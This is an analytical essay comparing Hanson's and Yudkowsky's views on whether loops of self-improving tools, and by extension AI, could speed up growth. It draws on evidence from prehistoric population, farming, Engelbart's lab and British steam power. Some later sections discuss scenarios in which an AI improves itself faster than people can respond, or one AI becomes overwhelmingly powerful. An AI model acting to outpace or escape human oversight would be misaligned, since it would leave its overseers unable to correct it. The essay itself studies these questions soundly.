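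Better genetic methods haven't made matters much clearer. Wangjie Hu, Ziqian Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, concluded from modern genomes that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song (2025) disputed this in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya is likely a statistical artifact*. Specialists using the same kind of data disagree about whether humanity nearly died out, so nobody can use that data to tell whether population was growing by 0.0003 per cent a year.

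The same goes for Christiano's condition. Newberry gives zero as the typical growth rate of hunter-gatherers, but says there is too little reliable data to give a range. Population must have grown at some point, since a small group of apes became several million people, but nobody knows when. Hanson may well be right that the emergence of humans changed the pace of growth, but we have no measurements of the rate before it and hardly any after it.

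### Births, charcoal and genes

The evidence for farming is much richer. The French archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel used skeletons from cemeteries to look for changes in population growth. Where women have more children, young people make up a larger share of the living and therefore of the dead. Among skeletons aged 5 or over, he measured the share aged 5 to 19, leaving out younger children because their bones survive badly. His *When the World's Population Took Off* (2011) reports that this share rose abruptly in many regions when farming arrived. He interprets the rise as about two extra births per woman.

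Burial customs might explain some of this, if farmers were more willing than foragers to bury children among adults. But even if he is right about the two extra births, extra deaths must have cancelled nearly all of them over the long run. If population grew by 0.1 per cent a year and a generation lasted 25 years, each woman had on average 2.05 children who survived to have children of their own, compared with 2 in a population that isn't growing. The cemeteries are good evidence that farming changed family life, but much weaker evidence about growth over thousands of years.

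Other archaeologists estimate population by counting radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal and bone, so the number of dated samples from each century should roughly follow population. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) used this method to compare early farmers in Europe with foragers living in North America at the same time, and found that both populations grew at the same rate. Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* puts the rate for foragers in Wyoming and Colorado at 0.041 per cent a year, which doubles a population about every 1,700 years. Robert Kelly suggested that climate or biology had regulated long-term growth for most of the past 12,000 years, however people got their food.

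If that is right, farming did not speed up growth relative to foraging in the same period. But the growth rate could still have changed before industry. At 0.041 per cent a year, Hanson's 10,000 early humans would have become 4 million in less than 15,000 years, rather than two million years, so this rate can't have been normal for foragers through most of prehistory. Perhaps crashes kept wiping out the gains, or perhaps growth sped up for everyone when the last Ice Age ended. In the second case, the growth rate did rise around the time farming began, and farming was one result of that rise.

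In a genetic study that Newberry quotes, Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) found that farming populations grew five times as fast as hunter-gatherers had in their own earlier expansions. Zahid and colleagues instead compared farmers with foragers from the same period, so the two results could both be right if the warmer climate helped farmers and foragers alike. The genetic result also has the weakness of all estimates based on effective population size.

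Radiocarbon counts also have weaknesses. Old charcoal decays, so researchers must correct for what has vanished, and they dig more in some places and periods than in others. Christiano worried most that people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. If each person came to leave 50 per cent more datable material over a thousand years of settling down, this alone would look like growth of 0.04 per cent a year, as much as Zahid and colleagues measured. If settled people left less, the change would hide real growth. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between his view and the smooth one.

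If the counts are roughly right, they show a very uneven history. Garfinkel saw large, short spurts in many regions, followed by long periods of little growth or even decline. Archaeologists often link these spurts to the start of intensive farming. Christiano pointed out that the supposed turning point has a different date and cause in each region, and that a smooth process with enough randomness also produces spurts. Garfinkel admitted that he didn't know whether archaeologists had an independent definition of "intensive" farming or just used the word for whatever came before a spurt.

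Stephen Shennan and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agricultural booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, found the pattern of boom and decline across much of Europe. Philip Riris and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared declines in many parts of the world over 30,000 years. They found that farmers and herders suffered downturns more often than other people, but over time became better at withstanding and recovering from them. Disease may be one reason for the downturns. Frederik Seersholm and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers*, tested the remains of 108 early Scandinavians and found traces of plague in about one in six.

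Foragers had booms and declines too. Freeman, Mauldin and colleagues (2023) studied them in Central Texas in *Repeated long-term population growth overshoots and recessions among hunter-gatherers*. They suggest that working the land harder helps each household produce a surplus in the short term but makes the population less likely to level off smoothly later. This feedback loop limits its own growth and doesn't require farming.

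In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011), the economist Samuel Bowles estimated the calories that people obtained per hour of work, counting storage and processing as well as work in the field. He used archaeological evidence and records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools. He found that farming returned about three-fifths as much as foraging. The estimate is rough, because recent foragers live on land that farmers didn't want and nobody knows exactly how the first farmers worked. But the gap is large, and it fits Hanson's remark that the first farmers were hardly better than their ancestors at getting food. If farming had an advantage, it was probably that a hectare could feed more people, even if each had to work harder.

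### Was early farming a loop of improving tools?

Hanson's view requires that tools improved one another, not only that population grew faster. Farming offers many possible examples, since crops, storage, permanent houses, animals, metal and writing could each help improve some of the others.

The early links are the best documented. In *Evidence for food storage and predomestication granaries 11,000 years ago in the Jordan Valley* (2009), Ian Kuijt and Bill Finlayson described purpose-built granaries at Dhra' that are at least a thousand years older than fully domesticated crops. People there were storing wild grain. Stored seed could be sown again, and repeated sowing and harvesting gradually favoured plants that suited farmers, such as cereals that keep their grain on the stalk until harvest. In *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication revealed by an expanding archaeological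 record* (2014), Dorian Fuller and colleagues found that such changes took from several centuries to several millennia, at similar speeds in different parts of the world.

Animals and crops formed a closed cycle in which herds could eat straw and stubble, and their dung fertilised the fields. *Crop manuring and intensive land management by Europe's first farmers* (Amy Bogaard and colleagues, 2013) measured nitrogen isotopes in charred grain and pulses from 13 sites and found signs of manuring from about 5900 BCE onwards.

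| Link | Early evidence | Time since the helping tool first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent houses aid storage | Granaries at Dhra', about 9300 BCE | About 3,000 years |
| Herds aid crops | Manured grain in Europe, about 5900 BCE | About 2,500 years |
| Writing aids storage | Grain accounts in Mesopotamia, about 3300 BCE | Almost none |
| Metal aids crops | Iron ploughshares and sickles, after about 1000 BCE | About 4,000 years after copper smelting |

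These delays are upper limits, since the earliest surviving evidence of a practice usually dates from after it began. The links back to the start of the cycle are harder to find. Grain fed the people who smelted copper and kept accounts, but it didn't directly improve their tools. Writing clearly helped officials track grain. A Sumerian text from about 1700 BCE gives advice to farmers, but nobody has shown that it increased harvests.

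A slow cycle also needs very large gains to affect growth much. If one cycle takes 1,000 years and makes the tools 5 per cent better, they improve by 0.005 per cent a year. For mutual improvement alone to explain population growth of 0.07 per cent a year, each thousand-year cycle would have to double output. Much of the growth probably had simpler causes. Garfinkel lists several, only some of which are cases of tools improving tools: the clearing of new land, the spread of crops and animals, the accumulation of draft animals, and small improvements that farmers learned through practice.

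Most of the farming era's growth may even have been a one-off gain that spread very slowly. McEvedy and Jones write that European foragers rarely reached a density of 0.1 people per square kilometre, while early farmers there usually lived at about 1. If farming multiplied density by ten everywhere and took 5,000 years to spread, population would grow by 0.046 per cent a year throughout, even with no further improvement in farming, and this would look like a new growth mode.

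McEvedy and Jones's own account roughly follows this pattern. The growth that began with farming slowed after 500 BCE and stopped by about 200 CE. They thought populations at both ends of the Old World had by then reached, or slightly exceeded, the number their technology could support. A second cycle came later and ended with the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The figures are so poor that the stop around 200 CE is no better established than the rise before it. If growth did stop, though, farming brought only a temporary boom, which would not count as one of Hanson's three.

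Farming easily passes one of the tests for a historical episode, because it came to produce most of what people consumed. There is much less evidence on loop gain. More food led to more people, who could clear more land and try more things, but land was scarce and each additional worker produced less. Nobody has measured whether the tools improved fast enough to offset this.

### Data that would decide between the three views

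A sudden change in growth may not show up in world totals. Farming began at different times in different regions, and McEvedy and Jones thought that Africa south of the Sahara and the Americas went through their first long rise later than most of Europe and Asia. If growth jumped in every region, but thousands of years apart, growth in the world total would still change gradually. Researchers could instead line up regional records by the date when farming arrived in each place.

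If Hanson is right, the growth rate should jump soon after that date and then stay at its new level, on average, for thousands of years. On Roodman's curve, it should keep rising as the economy grows. World population grew 34-fold between 5000 BCE and 1 CE in McEvedy and Jones's figures, so with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 the growth rate should have risen about sevenfold. If industry was the only lasting change, farmers' growth rate, averaged over several booms and declines, should be about the same as that of the foragers before them.

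Long records with moderate errors would help more than short, precise ones, as long as the errors didn't change systematically when people settled down. Growth rates of 0.04 and 0.06 per cent a year lead to totals that differ by 35 per cent after 1,500 years, and estimates for 1 CE differ by much more than that. After 5,000 years, the totals differ by a factor of 2.7.

That last condition is the hardest, but researchers could check it by comparing counts of charcoal, houses and graves with census figures from the same places. China is a good candidate, because Han dynasty officials counted nearly 60 million people in 2 CE, and Christiano thought the Chinese population series was the only one likely to be informative on its own. If charcoal counts there followed the official counts through known booms and disasters, researchers could trust them more for earlier centuries. For the time before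 farming, they would need evidence reaching back well before the end of the Ice Age, from regions with different climates. Otherwise they could not distinguish the effects of farming from those of a warmer climate.

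## The view that economic growth is the wrong thing to count

Better population records might show whether Hanson, Roodman or Garfinkel is right, but Yudkowsky would still think all three measured the wrong thing. He cares whether an improvement also improves the process that produces improvements. A plough that doubles the harvest matters little to him unless it also makes people better at inventing things.

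One of his examples is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Someone who runs it on its own code gets a faster compiler, but usually only once, because the faster version finds the same improvements as the old one. Even a compiler that could use its extra speed to look for more improvements might not become much faster. If it gains 20 per cent on the first pass and each further gain is a fifth of the one before, it ends up only 25 per cent faster.

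### Cascades, cycles and insights

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes several ways in which steady effort can produce what looks like a sudden jump.

In a *cascade*, one advance leads to a different one. Yudkowsky guesses that our ancestors' skill at modelling other minds led to modelling their own, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded wit. Each step happened to put another within easy reach, so natural selection didn't have to speed up.

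He sees farming the same way. He accepts that it was a turning point, but he doubts that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing. He thinks farming mattered because of what came after it. Settled people traded repeatedly and kept records of debts, which led to writing, and surplus food supported cities where someone could spend a whole life on one subject. He suspects that going from a hundred farmers who occasionally think about a subject to one specialist is a bigger step than going from one hunter-gatherer to a hundred farmers.

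That contradicts Kremer's assumption that everybody has the same chance of inventing something. Yudkowsky has no measurements to support his guess. If writing mattered most, invention should have sped up only once people could write, thousands of years after farming began. McEvedy and Jones estimate that population was rising quickly well before then, but Yudkowsky wouldn't accept population as a measure of invention.

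A *cycle* repeatedly feeds the output of a process back into it, as when someone reinvests the interest on their savings. Hanson's aid cycles are less regular, because the toolmaker has to find a new way to improve the file each time.

An *insight* is an idea, such as Newton's calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky compares it to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, which could make far more kinds of protein than it made when it evolved. Insights can lead to other insights, but nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. An insight that doubled the speed of all toolmaking would work like suddenly doubling the number of toolmakers in the file-and-chisel model.

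### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a cycle is the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that this factor would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the reactor, so his team kept neutron-absorbing rods in place as they added layer 57. On 2 December 1942, they pulled out the last rod in steps.

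After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Below a factor of 1, every chain of splits dies out, but uranium keeps giving off a few stray neutrons that start new ones. At a factor of 0.9, each stray neutron leads to a chain of ten neutrons on average, including itself. At 0.99 the average is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. The count can therefore rise greatly while the reaction still depends entirely on the stray neutrons.

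At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches. The factor reached 1.0006, and the count no longer levelled off. In Yudkowsky's account, the count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing more than 16,000-fold. With a factor of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Someone who expected the 57th layer to behave much like the first 56 would have been badly wrong.

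The speed of the reaction depended on how long the neutrons were delayed. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that about 0.6 per cent of them came late, from the decay of fragments left by earlier splits. Without those late neutrons, the factor would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought the factor to the same 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Two loops of tools with the same loop gain can likewise run at very different speeds.

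A pile with a constant multiplication factor above 1 grows exponentially, while a loop of tools with a gain above 1 grows faster than that. Yudkowsky accepts that a self-improving AI would also be less regular than the pile, since nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggests asking what its *average* multiplication factor would be.

One reader objected that Hanson had no reason to dispute any of this. The reader thought that if anyone in the debate resembled Fermi, it was Hanson, who claimed to have an established theory and used it to make a prediction. Another reader answered that Fermi had described an exact mechanism and tested it, whereas Hanson was drawing a rough line through several historical events. But this reader added that Yudkowsky had no mathematical model to quantify his own view either.

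### When the improver itself changes

Yudkowsky doesn't object to extending a trend while its causes stay the same. In 2008 he said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as far as 2015. But human engineers produced that trend, and their brains had run at the same speed throughout. He thinks we can learn very little from the trend about how fast engineers would progress if they thought a million times faster.

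*Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) considers a simpler case, in which the speed of computers has doubled every 18 months. These could be 18 calendar months or 18 months of thinking and experimenting by researchers. Past data fit both readings equally well, because the two have always been the same for human researchers.

Suppose the researchers are themselves software, running on the chips they design. If chip progress depends on calendar time, each doubling still takes 18 months. If it depends on the researchers' own time, the first doubling takes 18 months and leaves them working twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. All the doublings together would fit into three years, though physical limits would stop them first. If chip progress stalled for ten years of the researchers' time after six doublings, the stall would last about two months of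 calendar time.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this will happen. He uses it to show that a long, steady trend may not predict what happens once the improver changes. He is right about that, because no amount of data can separate two explanations that have always gone together. But the example doesn't show which explanation is true. Building a chip factory takes calendar time, so he has to assume that the researchers' robots speed up along with their minds. Hanson complained that the model leaves out things that even the simplest growth models include. He also pointed out that several causes of growth can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, as in the file-and-chisel model when its loop gain is below 1.

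Yudkowsky claims to predict only the direction of the change. He would say that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve. His view is therefore less likely to be wrong than Hanson's forecasts of a doubling time of weeks, but it is also much harder to test.

### Hanson's defence of growth economics

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of the debate arguing about which concepts to use. Hanson thinks every prediction ignores most details, and that which ones to keep depends on the purpose. For example, you need a hammer's weight and volume to judge how hard it is to carry, but you need to know who owns it to guess who will have it tomorrow. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which growth feeds back more strongly into further growth, suddenly speeding up a system whose abilities depend mainly on what it knows. Economists have studied such systems for decades,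 and thousands of researchers have tried out their concepts on real cases. Yudkowsky had worked out most of his concepts himself, and few others had used them.

Hanson was right that the relevant economics already existed. Yudkowsky had written that economists mostly leave the source of new discoveries unexplained, and after readers corrected him he added a note that the field is called endogenous growth theory. The idea production function, with its exponent *φ*, comes from that field. But economists have estimated *φ* from data on human researchers. If something other than humans does the research, the equation may still work, but those estimates would no longer be useful.

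In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson also compares Yudkowsky's view with the historical record. He reads Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how deeply they change the process of improvement. Changes to the process itself, such as the move from natural selection to brains with culture, matter most, followed by improvements within a process, such as sex, writing and science. That ranking puts writing above farming, but Hanson's curves show a jump at farming and none at writing.

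Yudkowsky can reply that farming mattered because it led to writing and specialised work. This reply is convenient, since nearly every speed-up led to something he could credit instead. But Hanson's evidence isn't strong enough to refute him, because the farming jump rests on the population guesses that Garfinkel criticised.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, finds a set of tools that aid one another and spends millions on improving them. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, so that its toolmakers always work with better tools than anyone else. It reveals itself only when its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

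The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose 1962 report proposed using computers to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart's definition of this goal, quoted in Nielsen (2015), excludes "isolated clever tricks" and describes a whole way of working, with new methods and notation as well as machines. His team was to build such tools and then use them to build better ones.

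In 1968, after his team had worked on this for years, Engelbart showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, interactive text, video conferencing, email and hypertext (the linked documents later familiar from the web). Hanson called it a "perfect storm" for his scenario, because Engelbart had understood years before almost anyone else that computer tools could improve one another, and had foreseen what many of them would look like.

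In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson writes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. The team's tools did not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

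Yudkowsky gave a different explanation. If Engelbart expected better editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. The hard part of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and the mouse doesn't help with that. It doesn't help with the hard part of inventing the next computer either. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

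Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools. A spreadsheet, for example, may save an accountant hours every day without helping the people who design computers.

Either explanation would account for Engelbart's failure, and both could be true, so his case doesn't help us choose between them. It is also only one case, Hanson gives no measurements of the team's productivity, and the loss of funding ended the experiment early. But it is evidence against the view that foresight, skill and promising tools are enough for one team to pull far ahead.

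In a broader sense Engelbart succeeded, because nearly everyone came to use a mouse. Yudkowsky described this as a slow cascade that mixed into ordinary economic growth.

### Whether one group could keep the loop to itself

UberTool depends on secrecy as well as on good tools. In 2008 Hanson listed the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead. A lead grows when past success makes the next success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when rivals learn what the leader is doing, especially if shared standards make that knowledge easier to use. It also shrinks when firms need one another's products, because the leader's suppliers gain too.

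Hanson used these conditions to explain why the ancestors of today's living things left no trace of any rival form of life, while farmers and industrialists gained a much less complete advantage over their neighbours. He thinks the difference arose mainly because information had begun to leak more easily, partly through shared standards, and he expects such leaks to limit any future leader.

Yudkowsky accepted every condition on the list and added one that he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Suppose rivals copy each improvement one year after the leader makes it. If the leader's tools double in quality every five years, they stay about 15 per cent better than its rivals' tools, but if they double every month, they stay about 4,000 times as good. Leaks therefore protect the followers only if copying is quick compared with the leader's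 doubling time. Copying might speed up too, since stolen software can be used without a year of toolmaking first.

Dependence on suppliers also limits a leader, which is why Yudkowsky agreed that a company like UberTool would fail. If a team produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a private tool that makes its members 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5 per cent, because the other 99 per cent still comes from outside at the old pace. Engelbart's team, for example, needed better chips, and better text editing would not have enabled it to make them.

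Yudkowsky thinks an AI could escape this limit by taking over more and more of the work that outsiders do. Hanson saw no reason an AI should build on its past successes better than a human team does. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

They could each be partly right. Firms that help one another improve can accelerate as a group even when no single firm could do so alone. Improvements would then greatly help the firms make further improvements, as Yudkowsky expects, but only because the firms traded with and copied one another. Growth would speed up for all of them, and a firm that cut itself off to protect its secrets would fall behind.

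### Returns on reinvested thinking

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky restated his side in terms closer to economics. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky asks what returns such a machine would get from reinvesting its thinking in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which would increase its ability to make further improvements. The returns depend on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

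In the first of several possibilities he sketches, thinking has such steeply diminishing returns that the result grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work give a result of 6.908. Adding that result to the original work raises the next result only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of copies of a brilliant mathematician would then achieve little more than one copy.

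In the middle of the range, AI speeds up growth gradually because each system is small compared with the whole economy and depends on it for most of its progress. World output might eventually double in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. He takes the world economy's steady growth as a sign that its multiplication factor is just above 1. However, the number of researchers also grew during the last century, so the factor may have been below 1, with the added researchers driving growth much as a rising supply of outside neutrons would have raised the output of Fermi's pile before the last pull of the rod.

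In the most extreme scenario, an AI improves itself much faster than people can respond. It could rewrite its software or get access to more computers without waiting for a new chip factory, so these gains are like the immediate neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky's case for strong returns relies partly on human evolution. If intelligence became enormously harder to improve at each stage, going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He calls this argument incredibly oversimplified, and the time natural selection needed may be a poor guide to how hard engineers would find the same step.

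The report also considers a worldwide population of AIs that improve one another, in which case strong returns would not imply a single winner. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would contradict it. Hanson had asked for something similar in 2008, an argument worked out in as much detail as economists usually provide.

### What would separate the two views

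In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested an experiment to see how quickly engineers at the chipmaker Intel could produce the next generation of chips with different computers. They would have only computers from 1998, or computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they gained the speed but none of the knowledge. He guessed that a doubling would take 17 or 19 months instead of 18, which would mean that faster computers did little to speed up their own improvement. A reader replied that engineers could not design current chips on machines from 1998. Yudkowsky thought Intel would link many of them together, but neither had any figures.

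An experiment of this kind could test both parts of the disagreement if it ran for several rounds. One group would get better tools while its staff and everything it bought from outside stayed the same. If the gains shrank quickly from round to round, as they did for the compiler, the loop would be too weak to matter much. If each round sped up the next, the experimenters could then cut the group off from new outside ideas and products. Hanson would expect the group's progress to slow sharply without all those small insights. If it kept accelerating, something like UberTool would be possible. Laboratories that use AI systems to build AI can already try parts of this experiment.

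World output would be a poor substitute for such a test. A company whose tools doubled every month could remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it became most of it, so growth figures would support Yudkowsky's view only when it was too late for them to be of much use. A slower acceleration that reached thousands of firms at about the same time would instead favour Hanson's view of who gains from such a loop.

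Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if minds that thought a million times faster than human engineers progressed more slowly than those engineers. A less extreme case would be easier to check. If machines came to do most of the work of designing better machines, much faster than people had, and the designs still improved at the old rate, then changing what does the designing would have mattered far less than he thinks.

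## What started industrial growth and kept it going

Hanson, Roodman and Garfinkel all accept that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. If tools improving each other ever caused a lasting change in the growth rate, the evidence should be best for this period, because people kept records of engines, prices and wages. Historians can trace one cycle of improvement, through steam, coal and iron, almost step by step.

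### From the mine pump to Watt's cylinder

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen set up a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, in the English Midlands. Pumps like his let miners work deeper seams. At nearby Coalbrookdale, Abraham Darby had begun in 1709 to smelt iron with coke (coal baked to drive off impurities) instead of charcoal. By the 1720s the ironworks there was casting engine cylinders in iron, which cost less than brass. Steam pumps therefore helped supply the coal used to make cheaper iron, which in turn made the pumps cheaper.

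Newcomen's engine wasted most of its fuel. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The next charge of steam then had to reheat the cylinder. In 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser, which let the cylinder stay hot. For years he could not build a good full-sized engine, because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough to stop steam leaking past the piston.

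The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved this problem. He had patented a machine for boring cannon in 1774 and soon built one for cylinders, with a cutting bar supported at both ends to keep it straight. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to about the thickness of a shilling. One of the first two engines Boulton and Watt put to work, in 1776, blew air into Wilkinson's own furnace. From 1783 their engines could also turn a shaft, which let them drive hammers, mills and machine shops.

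Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that a Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and a Watt engine burned 12.5. High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Wilkinson's contribution to the improvement from Newcomen's engine to Watt's cannot be separated from Watt's own, because a good condenser saved little coal if the cylinder leaked.

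The link from pumps to coal is weaker than the story suggests. The table uses the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy consumption in England and Wales, as reported in *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021). A petajoule is roughly the heat from burning 35,000 tons of coal.

| Year | Coal (petajoules) | Coal's share of all energy | Growth per year since previous date |
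|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 11% | |
| 1700 | 84 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 1750 | 141 | 61% | 1.0% |
| 1800 | 409 | 79% | 2.2% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 92% | 2.9% |

Coal already supplied half of all energy before Newcomen built his pump, and coal use grew more slowly in the half-century when the pump appeared than it had before. Pumps may have prevented a worse slowdown as miners exhausted the shallow seams. But the coal boom came before the pump and created the flooded mines that made it worth buying.

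Steam engines did not burn most of the coal either. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800. If every engine had burned 20 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and never stopped, they would have used about a fifth of the country's coal. Most of the rest heated homes or went to industries that needed heat.

Some links in the cycle also fit Hanson's definition of aid only loosely. An engine that replaces a water wheel in a machine shop lets the lathes run in more places, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

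A loop with a gain above 1 should have sped up over time, but Crafts's figures show no such pattern. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 to 5.2 per cent a year in every period he studied from 1760 to 1910. The real cost of steam power fell by 2.8 per cent a year up to 1800, stayed flat for the next thirty years (by his assumption), fell by 3.5 per cent a year between 1850 and 1870, and then fell more slowly. That looks like a few separate improvements that each took decades to exploit, rather than a loop that fed on itself, although demand for power also limited the number of engines.

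### How much steam added to growth

Crafts used *growth accounting*, which divides an economy's growth among its sources. One source is the increase in engine power per worker, weighted by the share of national income earned from the engines. Between 1850 and 1870 this power grew by 5.2 per cent a year and the share was 1.2 per cent, so it added about 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. The other source is cheaper power, which saved resources worth 1.2 per cent of output over those twenty years and so added another 0.06 points a year. Crafts made the same two calculations for railways.

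| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Percentage points a year added to growth in British output per worker.*

Crafts reports estimates of British growth that imply output per worker rose by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831 and 1.2 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873. On these figures, steam accounts for around a twentieth of the growth in the first period and a quarter in the second. Its largest contribution came about a century after Watt's patent.

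Total output, the measure Hanson uses, grew by 0.6 per cent a year in 1760–80 and 2.4 per cent a year in 1831–73. Of the 1.8-point increase, 0.65 points came from faster capital accumulation, 0.4 from a faster-growing workforce and 0.75 from faster productivity growth. Steam contributed about 0.3 points, roughly a sixth of the increase, partly through capital and partly through productivity.

Steam engines spread slowly in Britain because steam power took a long time to become cheaper than water power. In 1830 steam and water each supplied about 160,000 horsepower, and a horsepower of steam in a Lancashire mill cost £20.40 a year, the same as in 1800. By 1870 the cost had fallen to £8, and steam supplied nine-tenths of all power. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of the steam power, and farms hardly used any.

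This method measures steam's contribution, but it doesn't estimate how fast Britain would have grown without the engine. Investors might have spent the money on better water wheels instead. The method also misses indirect gains, such as those from reorganising a factory around a steadier source of power. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850, because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and Birmingham and Manchester had grown up on canals. He expects they were larger after 1850, so counting them would make steam's contribution larger but no earlier.

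### Machine tools that make machine tools

A machine tool holds a cutting edge and guides it across metal, so accuracy depends less on the worker's hand. Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built a screw-cutting lathe, in which a long master screw drew the cutter along the turning metal at an exact pace. The lathe could cut a new screw to serve as the master in another lathe. A copied screw is no more accurate than the original, but Maudslay's workshop also trained people who knew how to remove errors.

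In 1840 the engineer Joseph Whitworth publicised a way to make a flat metal plate without already having one. Suppose a worker scrapes two plates until they fit each other perfectly. Both may be flat, or one may be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. The worker then makes a third plate and keeps scraping until each of the three fits both of the others. Two domed plates can't fit together, and neither can two hollow ones, so all three must be flat. Flat surfaces made it possible to build more accurate lathes and planing machines, which cut flatter surfaces. In 1841 Whitworth proposed a standard set of screw threads, so that a nut from one workshop would fit a bolt from another.

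Whitworth said in 1856 that finishing a square foot of iron by hand had cost 12 shillings in labour thirty years earlier. By 1856 a planing machine did it for less than a penny, a fall of more than 99 per cent. The historian A. E. Musson accused Whitworth of exaggerating about other matters, so the size of the fall is somewhat uncertain, but there is no doubt that the cost fell.

MacLeod and Nuvolari (2009) report in *'Glorious Times'* that mechanical engineering employed only 3.2 per cent of Britain's manufacturing workers in 1851, and that two-thirds of its 677 firms had fewer than ten men. But it had grown by 9.4 per cent a year over the previous decade, faster than any other branch of manufacturing. They conclude from their own study of patents that it was the main source of technical progress in the period. Karl Marx had already argued that modern industry could sustain itself only once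 it made machines with machines. He thought this had happened on a growing scale only since about 1850.

Rapid hiring makes the strength of this loop hard to judge. The number of people in the trade grew by 9.4 per cent a year, multiplying by about two and a half in ten years, so much of the improvement may have come from extra effort. But if cheaper machines sold better and the added sales paid for those engineers, the hiring was part of a wider loop.

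Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, explained how improvements spread between industries in the United States. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles sold different products, but they all had to cut and grind metal into exact shapes and faced the same problems. Rosenberg called this *technological convergence*. It gave toolmakers enough customers to specialise. Once a toolmaker had solved a problem for one customer, it could sell the solution to the others.

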